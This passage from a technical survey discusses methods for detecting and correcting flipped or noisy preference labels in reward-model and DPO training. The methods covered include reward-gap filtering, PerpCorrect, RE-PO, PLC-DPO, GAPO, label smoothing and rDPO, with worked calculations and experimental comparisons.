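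Three pairs show the range of mean reward gaps. When a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, the chosen reply was "That's a tough one" and the rejected reply gave a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean gap for that pair was −5.86. The near-tie about a running routine had a mean gap close to zero. When a user asked for a singer's home address, annotators chose a refusal over a reply that claimed to supply it, and the gap was 9.16.

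Such large gaps are hard to reconcile with uniform noise. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of −5.86 means that only 0.3% of labels would favour the recorded choice. If 20% of all labels were flipped at random, that share would be at least 20%. So either annotators rarely make mistakes on pairs this clear, or the reward models are overconfident. Either way, it would be wrong to put the raw gap into the flip formula with a noise rate of 20%.

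The ten models disagreed more about pairs at the two extremes than about those in the middle. The standard deviation was 0.75 for the test-study pair, 0.99 for the address pair and only 0.22 for the running pair. A low standard deviation therefore doesn't imply a clear preference, since the models can agree that two replies are about equally good. It also measures only the variation that comes from the order of the data, so it would not reflect an error that all ten models learned from the shared labels.

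Wang and colleagues checked the gaps against another judge by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which the reward models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by mean gap and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of those in the highest group. This fits the Bayesian picture well, since strongly negative gaps suggest wrong labels and gaps near zero suggest near-random ones. But the lowest group is only the bottom 3% of about 17,000 validation pairs, so the 16.4% figure can't be applied to the whole quarter of training pairs with negative gaps, many of which are close to zero.

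The researchers then divided the training set into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each.

| Pairs used, from lowest gap | Accuracy on validation pairs |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% (two groups) | Worse than random guessing |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% |
| Above 40% | Well above random |
| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best |

Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made those groups useful for training and improved accuracy on the validation set. Soft labels replace the target of 1 with a smaller number, so the loss no longer pushes the predicted probability toward 1. They reduced the damage from the lowest tenth, had almost no effect on a group of near-ties, and helped considerably on the highest tenth, where the training loss otherwise fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was learning superficial patterns from these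 easy pairs.

Part of this result follows from how the groups were formed. The lowest groups contain labels that contradict the dataset's main pattern, so a model trained only on them will learn something close to the reverse of that pattern and fail on validation pairs that follow it. This would happen whether the labels were mistakes or came from a minority of annotators with different tastes. The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence of real errors, though it measures agreement with a single judge's preferences.

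Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the full dataset after reversing or softening the labels of pairs with negative gaps. On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model scored higher than the models trained on corrected labels, though its accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. On labels from GPT-4, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated, while the other models were stable and better overall. A developer with only the noisy validation set would therefore have chosen the worse model. The differences between methods came mainly from validation pairs with negative or small gaps, whose labels are the least trustworthy.

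The corrections also helped in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, a language model trained against the ordinary reward model moved away from its starting point rapidly and erratically late in training, while models trained against the corrected reward models moved steadily. GPT-4 judged the models trained with the corrections clearly better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on ordinary requests. The helpfulness test used only 100 prompts. GPT-4 had also supplied the cleaner validation labels, so its judgments are not fully independent of the evidence based on those labels.

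The cut-offs at 20% and 40% are specific to HH-RLHF. In a dataset with 6% noise, flipped labels could make up at most 30% of the bottom fifth, so reversing that fifth would introduce more errors than it corrected. Later work has tried to avoid both a fixed cut-off and a separate ensemble. *PLC-DPO* estimates the state of each label during training and allows a tie as one of the states. It tests this approach on artificially ambiguous pairs and on pairs that humans found ambiguous.

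### Perplexity and fifty clean pairs

Later in 2024, Kong, Xu and colleagues introduced PerpCorrect, a method that needs no reward model, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*. They first found that, across four datasets and 14 open models, the average perplexity difference between chosen and rejected completions was close to zero. On HH-RLHF it ranged from −0.11 to −0.20. On SHP it was slightly positive, meaning that the chosen completions had slightly higher perplexity on average. Half of the models were chat or instruction-tuned, and their averages were close to those of the base models, so general post-training is evidently not enough to make perplexity useful for detecting flipped labels.

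Kong and colleagues therefore train a surrogate, a copy of the language model that serves only to find bad labels:

1. They train the surrogate with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be correct.
2. They compute the perplexity difference of every pair in the noisy dataset and fit two bell curves to the results. The curves have equal widths and opposite means, one for clean pairs and one for flipped pairs.
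3. They take the pairs with the lowest differences as reliably clean and those with the highest as reliably flipped, reverse the labels of the latter, and train the surrogate further on both. The selected share grows by 2% of the dataset each round.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, keep the round with the least overlap between the curves, and reverse every label on the flipped side of the point where the curves cross.

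(The description of the last step in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round. It reverses labels below the threshold, although the paper's own definition associates high values with flips.)

The crossing point is the flip formula in another form. If the curves have means −mu and +mu and standard deviation s, a pair with perplexity difference x has log-odds of a flip equal to

log[epsilon / (1 − epsilon)] + 2 × mu × x / s².

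This matches the earlier formula with g = −2 × mu × x / s², so fitting the curves both estimates the noise rate and calibrates the scorer. Training the surrogate further can reduce the remaining label errors. With 20% noise, mu = 1 and s = 1, the best threshold leaves 11% of labels wrong, but this falls to under 2% if training moves the means to ±2. These calculations depend on the bell curves fitting well, which is easier to achieve with uniform flips than with errors that cluster on near-ties.

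The main experiments flipped labels uniformly at random and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. The table compares PerpCorrect followed by DPO with ordinary DPO and with rDPO, a version of DPO whose loss corrects for an estimated noise rate.

| Model, dataset and method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH: DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH: rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
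| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH: PerpCorrect | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| phi-2, OASST1: DPO | 66.9% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| phi-2, OASST1: rDPO | 64.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 45.2% |
| phi-2, OASST1: PerpCorrect | 71.3% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

PerpCorrect has a large advantage over DPO. On Golden HH, its advantage over rDPO is clear only at 40% noise, since at 20% and 30% it is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Golden HH is a variant of HH-RLHF, and accuracies above 95% suggest that it is far easier than the original, on which ordinary reward models reach about 68%. The results on OASST1, a collection of human-written and human-rated conversations, are therefore more informative. PerpCorrect lost less than 3 points there as noise rose from 10% to 40%. For RLHF with a reward model, PerpCorrect raised accuracy on Golden HH from 86.3% to 93.2% at 40% noise but made no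 real difference at 10%.

Accuracy depended on having enough clean pairs. With 40% noise on Golden HH, it was 81.4% with 10 clean pairs, 94.2% with 30, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. Fifty pairs are a small fraction of the 12,066 training pairs, but someone has to label them very carefully. The repeated scoring and training raised the running time from about 12 hours to 24 on one consumer graphics card.

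*Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) points to another weakness of perplexity. In a related task, it had language models judge solutions to mathematics problems and found that they were more likely to call a solution wrong when its perplexity was high. The paper treats perplexity as a measure of how much a text differs from the model's own style. Fifty clean pairs may not completely remove the influence of style, so a correct answer in an unusual style could look like a flipped label, especially in a dataset that combines human writing with text from several models.

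### When the scorer shares the annotators' bias

All these methods flag labels that go against the general pattern of the data. The main objection is that systematic errors are part of that pattern, so a scorer trained on biased labels will learn the bias and score the errors it causes as correct.

Suppose the longer completion is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in the other 300. Annotators label the 700 correctly but mistakenly choose the longer completion in 240 of the 300. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score longer completions higher. Its scores contradict only 60 labels, all of them correct. Reversing those labels would raise the share of wrong labels from 24% to 30%. A larger ensemble would not help, since every member would learn the same rule.

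The objection is strongest when bias makes most of the labels wrong on a recognisable kind of pair. If annotators had chosen the longer completion in only 120 of those 300 pairs, most of the labels would still be right, and a scorer able to recognise these pairs could learn the correct preference and contradict the 120 errors. But when most of the labels for a kind of pair are wrong, a scorer trained only on these labels cannot distinguish the errors from correct labels.

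One reply is to use a scorer from a different source, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared their gaps with GPT-4's labels. This helps only if the two sources have different biases. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour long answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A judge biased towards long answers would approve all 240 errors in the example. Tsai and colleagues also cite a study of "preference leakage", in which a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had generated the data and 3% to 9% when the generator came from the same model family. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) lists biases and systematic errors in automated ratings among the risks of its approach.

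Carefully labelled clean pairs, as in PerpCorrect, work better against a bias that affects many pairs. A random sample of 50 pairs from the example would contain about 15 in which the shorter completion is better, enough to contradict the rule that longer is better. But if a bias affects only 2% of pairs, the sample would contain one such pair on average and have a 36% chance of containing none. The developer would then have to suspect the bias in advance and choose clean pairs that test for it.

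A third approach uses a signal other than the direction of the gap. *Learning Where It Matters* gives less weight to pairs with brittle margins, which a small change to the model can sharply reduce. In tests that included length-dependent flips, bad labels were overrepresented among these pairs. But the researchers had added those flips to labels that otherwise followed the annotators' preferences. A bias present throughout the original labels might not make any margin brittle.

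Relabelling a sample can show whether the objection applies to a particular dataset, as long as the sample includes pairs the scorer did not flag. In the length example, careful annotators would find every flagged label correct and about a quarter of the unflagged ones wrong.

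## Removing, reversing or down-weighting suspect pairs

A developer with a list of suspect pairs can remove them, reverse their labels or give them less weight. The best action depends mainly on the list's precision, the share of flagged labels that are truly flipped.

### Three actions on one dataset

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and 2,000 flipped labels, and a detector flags 2,000 pairs with a precision of 65%. The flagged pairs then include 1,300 flipped labels and 700 correct ones, and the detector has missed 700 flips. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 8,000 pairs with a noise rate of 700 / 8,000 = 8.75%. Reversing the flagged labels instead keeps all 10,000 pairs but turns the 700 correct labels into errors. With the 700 missed flips, the noise rate is 1,400 / 10,000 = 14%.

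Removing suspect pairs leaves a cleaner but smaller dataset than reversing them. Training on noisy labels takes about 1 / (1 − 2 × epsilon)² times as many pairs as training on clean ones, so N noisy pairs are equivalent to about N × (1 − 2 × epsilon)² clean pairs. The untreated dataset is equivalent to 3,600 clean pairs, compared with about 5,400 after removal and about 5,200 after reversal. This ranking changes with the detector's precision, as the table shows for 2,000 flagged pairs.

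| Precision | Clean pairs' worth after removal | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,645 | 2,304 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| 65% | 5,445 | 5,184 |
| 80% | 6,480 | 7,056 |
| 95% | 7,605 | 9,216 |

Removing suspect pairs works better than leaving them unchanged once precision exceeds about 34%. Reversing them helps only when precision is above 50%, and works better than removal only above 70%.

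Down-weighting fits into the same calculation. Let flagged pairs have weight w and all others weight 1. At 65% precision, the unflagged group has 6,600 more correct labels than wrong ones, and the flagged group has 600 more wrong labels than correct ones. The dataset is then worth

(6,600 − 600w)² / (8,000 + 2,000w²)

clean pairs. Setting w to 1 means no treatment, 0 means removal and −1 means reversal. Halving the weight gives about 4,700, which is worse than removal. The maximum, 5,625, lies at w = −0.36, where the developer reverses the flagged labels but counts them for only about a third. With a precision of 40%, the best weight would be +0.29. Ordinary down-weighting therefore suits a detector that is wrong more often than right.

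All these figures are based on the assumption that the remaining errors are random. If the 700 missed flips all favour short completions, they push the model towards short completions, and adding more pairs with the same bias will not average this out.

### Estimating the chance of a flip during training

Several methods revise their suspicions as the model trains, instead of working from a fixed list. Three of them share one formula. Let p = sigmoid(m) be the model's probability for the recorded preference, and let e be the estimated chance that this label is flipped. The label is then what we would expect to see with probability (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p). Taking the negative logarithm as the loss gives an upward push on the margin of

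(1 − 2e) × p × (1 − p) / [(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)].

| Estimated flip chance e | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.013 | −0.30 | −0.050 |

Even an e of 0.2 nearly eliminates the effect of a label that the model strongly contradicts. The update reverses direction only when e exceeds one half. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate e.

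*When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu and colleagues, proposes FA-DPO, which estimates e for each pair with the logistic regression described earlier, using lengths, probabilities and implicit rewards. After a warm-up that fits the flip estimator using the language model's early predictions, the method updates the estimator and the language model in turn. Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data if the flip chances are accurate. They also prove that gradient descent quickly finds the flip estimator's parameters, but this assumes that the language model's predictions are already accurate.

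Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a separate e and estimate it by expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for data with hidden variables. The hidden variable here is whether a label is correct. For each batch, the method

1. computes the probability that each label is correct, which is (1 − e) × p / [(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)];
2. trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its reverse, weighted by that probability;
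3. moves each annotator's estimated reliability, 1 − e, a tenth of the way towards the average probability for that annotator's labels in the batch.

With the DPO loss, the second step produces the push in the formula above. RE-PO recomputes the probabilities at every step, so the push changes direction only for an annotator whose e is above one half, although Cao and colleagues describe the loss as turning towards the true preference when a label looks wrong. With e = 0.1 and a margin of −4, a label has a 14% chance of being correct but still pushes its margin upward with a strength of 0.12. RE-PO therefore weakens the push from most suspect labels and rarely reverses it.

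The main experiments used AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama 3 8B. The training data did not identify annotators, so the method used one e for all labels. The seven-point gain on Mistral came from an initial reliability of 0.9, but starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

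Reliability-Weighted DPO, by Luo and colleagues, gives each pair its own e and penalises values above zero. It divides each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all margins. In the language-model runs, a pair kept e = 0 unless its margin was more than 0.85 spreads below zero. Beyond that point, e rose as the margin fell further but stayed below one half, so those runs down-weighted suspect labels without reversing any. The calculation for a single dataset also supports down-weighting over reversal, because only 24% to 50% of the flagged labels were truly flipped after two passes.

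Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can find. Suppose someone knows the true reward gap d of a pair, and the label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Their best guess from one annotation about whether the label was flipped is still wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. That is 12% for a gap of 2. Finding every flip among n pairs requires gaps of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs, which corresponds to a preference probability of 99.99%. They also prove that a version of their method recovers the preference direction and the clear flips in a linear model, but the proof does not cover the settings of their language-model runs.

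### Building reversal into the loss

*PLC-DPO* treats every label as clean, flipped or tied. At each step, it subtracts a running average from the margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence for a clean label, a low one for a flipped label and one near zero for a tie. The method converts this evidence into three weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss for the reversed label and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. If no state clearly dominates, the method mostly uses the ordinary DPO loss. In the standard recipe, the first 7% of training uses DPO alone.

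Subtracting the average margin can make a pair look flipped even when the model agrees with its label. For example, if margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 scores −1.5. Reliability-Weighted DPO avoids this by not subtracting the average.

The *PLC-DPO* experiments compared several methods with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using one fixed recipe per method. The average win rate against DPO was 60.5% for PLC-DPO, 50.3% for Dr. DPO, an older reweighting method, and 49.2% for RE-PO. RE-PO's earlier gains did not carry over to this comparison, but a rival method's developers may not have tuned it well. PLC-DPO's win rate was 74.3% on Golden HH, 60.7% on UltraFeedback and about 50% on two cleaner datasets. With 30% added label flips, its win rate on the two cleaner datasets rose to 72.3% and 69.5% against DPO trained on the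 same noisy labels.

A reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 answers instead, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 56.75%, almost the same as the rival method ROPO's 56.5%.

Tests that removed parts of PLC-DPO support reversing suspect pairs. On four evaluation sets, the full method averaged 59.0% against DPO, compared with 51.6% without the flipped state and 53.4% for a version that only down-weighted uncertain pairs. But these four sets showed the clearest trend, and on two of the sets left out, the full method had scored below DPO with the same model.

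*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mixes in the reversed loss more sparingly. An earlier version of the paper called the method wDPO, but it is different from WDPO, a method for shifts in the data. After a warm-up period, CompassDPO corrects only a limited number of pairs that conflict with the preference the model is learning. It also shrinks the part of a pair's loss that lies far above the usual range, so that a few extreme pairs cannot dominate an update but hard examples keep some influence. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the method improved on DPO with four base models, especially when the researchers flipped some labels. That dataset had the lowest share of suspect labels in the Cleanlab estimates described earlier, so it has little natural noise to correct.

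Luo and colleagues also ran their method and PLC-DPO in the UltraFeedback experiment that showed DPO's decline under random flips. They measured what share of each method's total correction fell on labels they had flipped.

| Labels flipped | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: PLC-DPO | Win rate: Reliability-Weighted DPO | Correction on flips: PLC-DPO | Correction on flips: Reliability-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
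| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

The win rates are against DPO trained on the original labels. Both methods beat it at every noise rate, and they did about equally well. But when Luo and colleagues examined PLC-DPO's corrections on the final model, the corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. If the corrections during training were similar, it is hard to attribute PLC-DPO's success here to finding the flips.

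The *PLC-DPO* paper's own figures are more favourable. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight on the flipped state was 0.473 for altered labels and 0.197 for the rest, so the altered labels received about 38% of the total weight on that state. The two measurements come from different runs, and the paper's figure leaves out the step that returns uncertain pairs to ordinary DPO. Both methods also improved on DPO without added flips. They may have corrected existing errors in UltraFeedback, or helped for a reason unrelated to label errors, such as preventing the model from fitting every pair too closely.

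### Flips that follow a pattern

Random flips are the easiest to correct because they conflict with the rest of the data. Patterned flips can mislead a method that relies on that conflict. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), is an early method of this kind. It weights each pair in proportion to exp(−loss / beta′), where beta′ is a setting separate from DPO's beta. With beta′ = 1, the weight is proportional to the model's probability for the recorded label, so a pair at m = −4 gets about 1/55 of the weight of a pair at m = 4. On HH-RLHF with 40% random flips, Dr. DPO reached an accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 55.2% for DPO. It was already 2.6 points ahead without added flips, so only about one point of its 3.6-point lead is specific to the added noise.

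*Learning Where It Matters* tested Dr. DPO by training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with length-dependent label flips that made shorter completions look better. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO performed worse than plain DPO. The likely explanation is a feedback loop. Once the model has learned from the flips to favour short completions, pairs correctly labelled in favour of the longer completion have high losses. Dr. DPO then reduces their weight, which strengthens the mistaken preference for short ones.

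The paper's own method, GAPO, declined gradually in the same test and stayed ahead of the others. For each batch, it finds the small change to the model's parameters that would lower the average margin fastest, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins would fall sharply under that change. Since this weight does not depend directly on whether the model contradicts the label, GAPO may avoid the loop. But GAPO also divides log-probabilities by completion length, which DPO and Dr. DPO do not. This difference alone could help against flips based on length.

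GAPO is a weak detector even of random flips. With 20% of labels flipped, the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights contained 30.1% flips, and the fifth with the highest weights contained 16.9%. Removing the lowest fifth from the 10,000-pair example would reduce the dataset from the equivalent of 3,600 clean pairs to about 3,400. Keeping that fifth at the best possible weight would raise the equivalent to only 3,700. In a test with 20% random flips on Mistral 7B, GAPO's length-adjusted win rate was 27.8%, close to Dr. DPO's 27.4%, and each training step took about twice as long as with SimPO.

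Luo and colleagues also tested methods other than DPO in the linear-model simulation mentioned earlier. The table shows the average angle, in radians, between the true preference direction and the direction each method learned.

| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to an unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.377 | 0.577 |
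| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 |

None of the methods recovered much of the lost direction. They did reduce the total error under random flips, from 0.632 to 0.381 for Reliability-Weighted DPO, but mainly by restoring the size of the margins that noise had shrunk. Results were much better when the researchers flipped only clear-cut pairs, as an annotator's misclicks might. In that case the angle fell from 0.150 to 0.092, close to the 0.078 with correct labels, and 91% of the flags were correct.

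FA-DPO seems better suited to flips that follow a pattern, since its flip probability depends on the pair. But its features stay the same when the two completions swap places, so if annotators wrongly favour short completions, it gives labels favouring the short completion the same flip probability as labels favouring the long one. RE-PO has an advantage when a pattern comes from a few annotators, because it can compare their labels with everyone else's. If most annotators share the bias, that comparison favours the biased labels.

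So far, one direct test has shown that GAPO can handle one kind of patterned noise, while tests of the other methods have mostly shown that they can handle random flips.

### Hard pairs and minority views

A correct label can contradict the model because the model has not yet learned something. In mathematics, the model may assign a low probability to the correct answer to an unusual problem until it has learned the method. A rule that down-weights such pairs limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also weakens the training examples the model most needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) raises this problem for Dr. DPO, noting that a high loss may come from a clean but difficult comparison. The paper also describes KLDPO, a method for shifts in the data that, unlike Dr. DPO, gives more weight to pairs with above-average losses. A developer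 cannot decide from the loss alone whether a pair should get more weight or less.

The *PLC-DPO* comparison suggests that discarding pairs can hurt performance. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with the removal of suspect pairs. Its win rate against DPO on Nectar, averaged over three benchmarks, was 25.9% without added flips and 69.3% with 30% flips. This is consistent with ROPO discarding useful pairs when most labels are correct, but the experiment does not separate the effect of removal from that of the loss.

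Other evidence favours dropping hard pairs. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* removes the hardest and most ambiguous pairs from DPO training and reports a helpfulness score 34.8% above DPO's on PKU-SafeRLHF. Luo and colleagues also saw no harm from muting some labels when they had added no flips. The two sides are compatible if many hard pairs in common datasets are mislabelled, ambiguous or beyond the model. A carefully checked set of difficult problems would test the objection more fairly, because a high loss on those problems is much less likely to mean a wrong label.

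One compromise is to down-weight only parts of a completion. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, criticise methods that give a whole pair one weight, since a rejected answer may contain correct reasoning and a chosen one may contain an error. They prove that a bound on the damage from noise is smallest when a token's weight falls exponentially with the product of the flip probability and the size of the token's gradient. Both quantities are hard to obtain in practice, so PORT ranks tokens by probability and compares the two completions position by position. This comparison makes sense when two sentences are the same except that one names the wrong city, but if two answers are organised differently, the words at the same position may be unrelated.

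Minority views pose a different problem, because labels that look wrong may be honest. Suppose an annotator prefers brief answers where most others prefer thorough ones, and so disagrees with the majority on half of the pairs they label. Once the model has learned the majority's taste with large margins, RE-PO treats about half of this annotator's labels as wrong and sets their e near 0.5. The factor 1 − 2e is then close to zero, so their labels have almost no effect, even the ones everyone agrees with. If the annotator disagrees on more than half of the pairs, RE-PO starts using their labels in reverse.

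In MultiPref, where annotators diverged on 39% of pairs, often over length, Cao and colleagues found a reliable majority and a noticeable tail of down-weighted annotators. They do not establish how many in the tail were careless and how many had different tastes. AlpacaEval 2 cannot show this either, since it scores answers by a single AI judge's preferences and a model could gain points by ignoring a minority. Asking the down-weighted annotators to label some pairs again would help tell the two groups apart.

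### How a model can confirm its own errors

When a method uses a model's own margins to decide which labels to trust, it can discount the labels that would correct the model's errors. In Luo and colleagues' likelihood, the probability of the recorded labels stays exactly the same if every margin changes sign and every e becomes 1 − e. A model with all its preferences backwards can therefore fit the data as well as a correct model by treating nearly all labels as flipped. Their method avoids this solution by starting from an ordinary DPO fit and penalising distrust of the labels.

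RE-PO's update shows how a model could move towards such a solution. Suppose an annotator labels a group of similar pairs and is right 80% of the time, but the model has learned the wrong preference elsewhere and gives the correct labels a margin of −4. Starting from a reliability of 80%, RE-PO gives each correct label a 7% chance of being right and each flipped label more than 99%. These average 25% across the annotator's labels, which becomes the new reliability if the update fully replaces the old value. Because 25% is below one half, training now reverses the annotator's labels and reinforces the model's mistake. Another update with the same margins lowers the reliability to 19%.

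The actual algorithm moves more slowly and trains the model as it goes, so correct labels have time to change the margin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, but they saw no such failure with the instruction-tuned models they used. Under DPO, all margins start at zero, so the danger arises only after the model has learned something wrong from the labels. With losses that use no reference model, such as SimPO, the danger can exist from the first step.

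Repeated rounds of training make recovery harder. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that errors can accumulate when developers replace the reference model after each round of DPO. The new reference model already contains the previous round's mistakes, and margins in the next round are measured relative to that model.

The simplest protection is to delay corrections until after a warm-up. Removing both the warm-up and the confidence check lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The warm-up may be the less important of the two, since a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 57.9% without it. With 20% of labels flipped, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. PLC-DPO also treats its three weights as constants when it computes the gradient, which stops the model from lowering its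 loss by reclassifying a pair. None of these measures helps if the model still ranks a pair wrongly when corrections begin.

An outside check can reveal whether that has happened. On 8,000 held-out pairs, *PLC-DPO* compared the flip weights with the verdicts of a separate reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. When a pair whose label the reward model disagreed with was compared with one whose label it agreed with, the first had the higher flip weight 77.9% of the time. This is evidence against pure self-confirmation. However, the same reward model family also judged the main experiments, so any bias it shares with PLC-DPO would make both results look better.

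Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, reweight preference pairs without using trusted labels. They prove that, under ideal conditions, positive weights alone can undo the effect of noise. For example, if 80% of annotators prefer A and flips reduce its recorded share to 68%, labels for A need 1.88 times the weight of labels for B. Choosing those weights requires knowing which answer is better, so most earlier methods of this kind tune them on a small clean dataset. Qu and colleagues instead translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the model prefers the same completion under both wordings. They report larger gains at medium and high rates of random flips. This consistency check detects preferences that depend on incidental wording in the prompt, but it misses a model that always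 favours the longer answer, because the translation leaves both answers unchanged.

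## Label smoothing and losses corrected for a known noise rate

The methods described so far try to identify the wrong labels. A developer can instead change the loss in the same way for every pair, using only an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The two best-known changes, label smoothing and robust DPO (rDPO), have similar formulas, but label smoothing weakens the push towards every recorded label, while rDPO strengthens it. Below, e is the noise rate that the developer assumes, epsilon is the actual noise rate, and exp(x) is the exponential function.

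### Smoothing as a charge on the margin

In a 2023 note, Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write it as

(1 − e) × L(m) + e × L(−m).

L(−m) is log(1 + exp(m)), which equals L(m) + m, so the mixture simplifies to

L(m) + e × m.

Smoothing therefore keeps the DPO loss and adds a charge of e for each unit of margin. The slope is e − sigmoid(−m), which is zero at

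m = log((1 − e) / e).

A pair below this stationary point pushes its margin up, and a pair above it pushes its margin down.

If each label is flipped with probability e, the average loss of ordinary DPO is exactly the mixture above, so it balances at the same point, 2.2 for e = 0.1. Smoothing therefore has the same average effect as adding random flips to the dataset, but without the random variation.

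It follows that smoothing cannot undo flips that are already there. With a share epsilon of labels flipped and smoothing of e, the average push towards the better completion is

sigmoid(−m) − (epsilon + e − 2 × epsilon × e).

The bracket is the probability that exactly one of two independent flips occurs. If both rates are 10%, it is 0.18, and the margin settles at log(0.82 / 0.18), or 1.5, instead of the 2.2 that either rate would give alone. A developer who sets e to the true noise rate therefore discounts the labels twice. If both rates are 40%, the margin is only 0.08.

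Smoothing also does little to reduce the weight of any single flipped label. At a margin of −4, where the model strongly contradicts the label, e = 0.1 lowers the weight from 0.98 to 0.88. The same subtraction lowers the weight of a correctly labeled pair at a margin of 2.2 from 0.1 to 0.

Smoothing can limit memorisation. If the model learns each label separately, ordinary DPO keeps raising the margin of a flipped pair, whereas smoothing with e = 0.1 stops it at 2.2. That limit is loose when beta is 0.1, because the ratio of the two completions' probabilities can still reach 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times its value under the reference model.

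### Correcting the loss so that flips cancel

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues change the sign of the second term and rescale:

[(1 − e) × L(m) − e × L(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

They prove that the average of this loss over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels, provided e is the true noise rate. Take a pair whose margin, measured against the correct label, is m. With probability 1 − e the label survives, and the loss is the formula above. With probability e it flips, and m and −m change places. In the average, L(m) has the coefficient

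[(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e) = 1,

since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e. The coefficient of L(−m) is

[−(1 − e) × e + e × (1 − e)] / (1 − 2e) = 0.

Only L(m) remains. The proof uses no property of the logistic loss, so the same correction works for the hinge loss and the squared loss, and for reward models.

Replacing L(−m) by L(m) + m gives a shorter form of the corrected loss:

L(m) − [e / (1 − 2e)] × m.

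Where smoothing charges for margin, the correction pays for it. The table shows the upward push on the recorded margin for e = 0.1.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 2.2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| Smoothed | 0.882 | 0.400 | 0 | −0.082 |
| Corrected (rDPO) | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.143 |

A flipped label therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction under rDPO than under DPO, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out. The method works because the push from each correct label grows by the same amount, and correct labels outnumber flipped ones. Suppose ten similar pairs include one flip, and the model ranks all ten correctly with a margin of 4. The nine correct pairs together push the margin up by 1.287, and the flipped pair pushes it down by 1.107. The difference, 0.180, is what ten clean pairs would contribute under DPO, so the flip no longer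 creates a margin at which the upward and downward pushes cancel.

This cancellation only works when what the model learns from one pair carries over to others. For a pair that the model can learn separately, the corrected loss has no lower bound, because the weight pushing the margin up never falls below e / (1 − 2e), or 0.125 here. The margin then grows in proportion to training time rather than its logarithm. Once the model has memorised a flipped label with a margin of 4, the weight under rDPO is still 0.143, about eight times that under DPO.

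High noise rates make the problem worse. At e = 0.4, every weight lies between 2 and 3, so the corrected loss treats all pairs almost alike. Unlikelihood training, which lacks DPO's fading weight, collapsed into repetition when Rafailov and colleagues tried it, and rDPO gives up much of the protection that weight provides.

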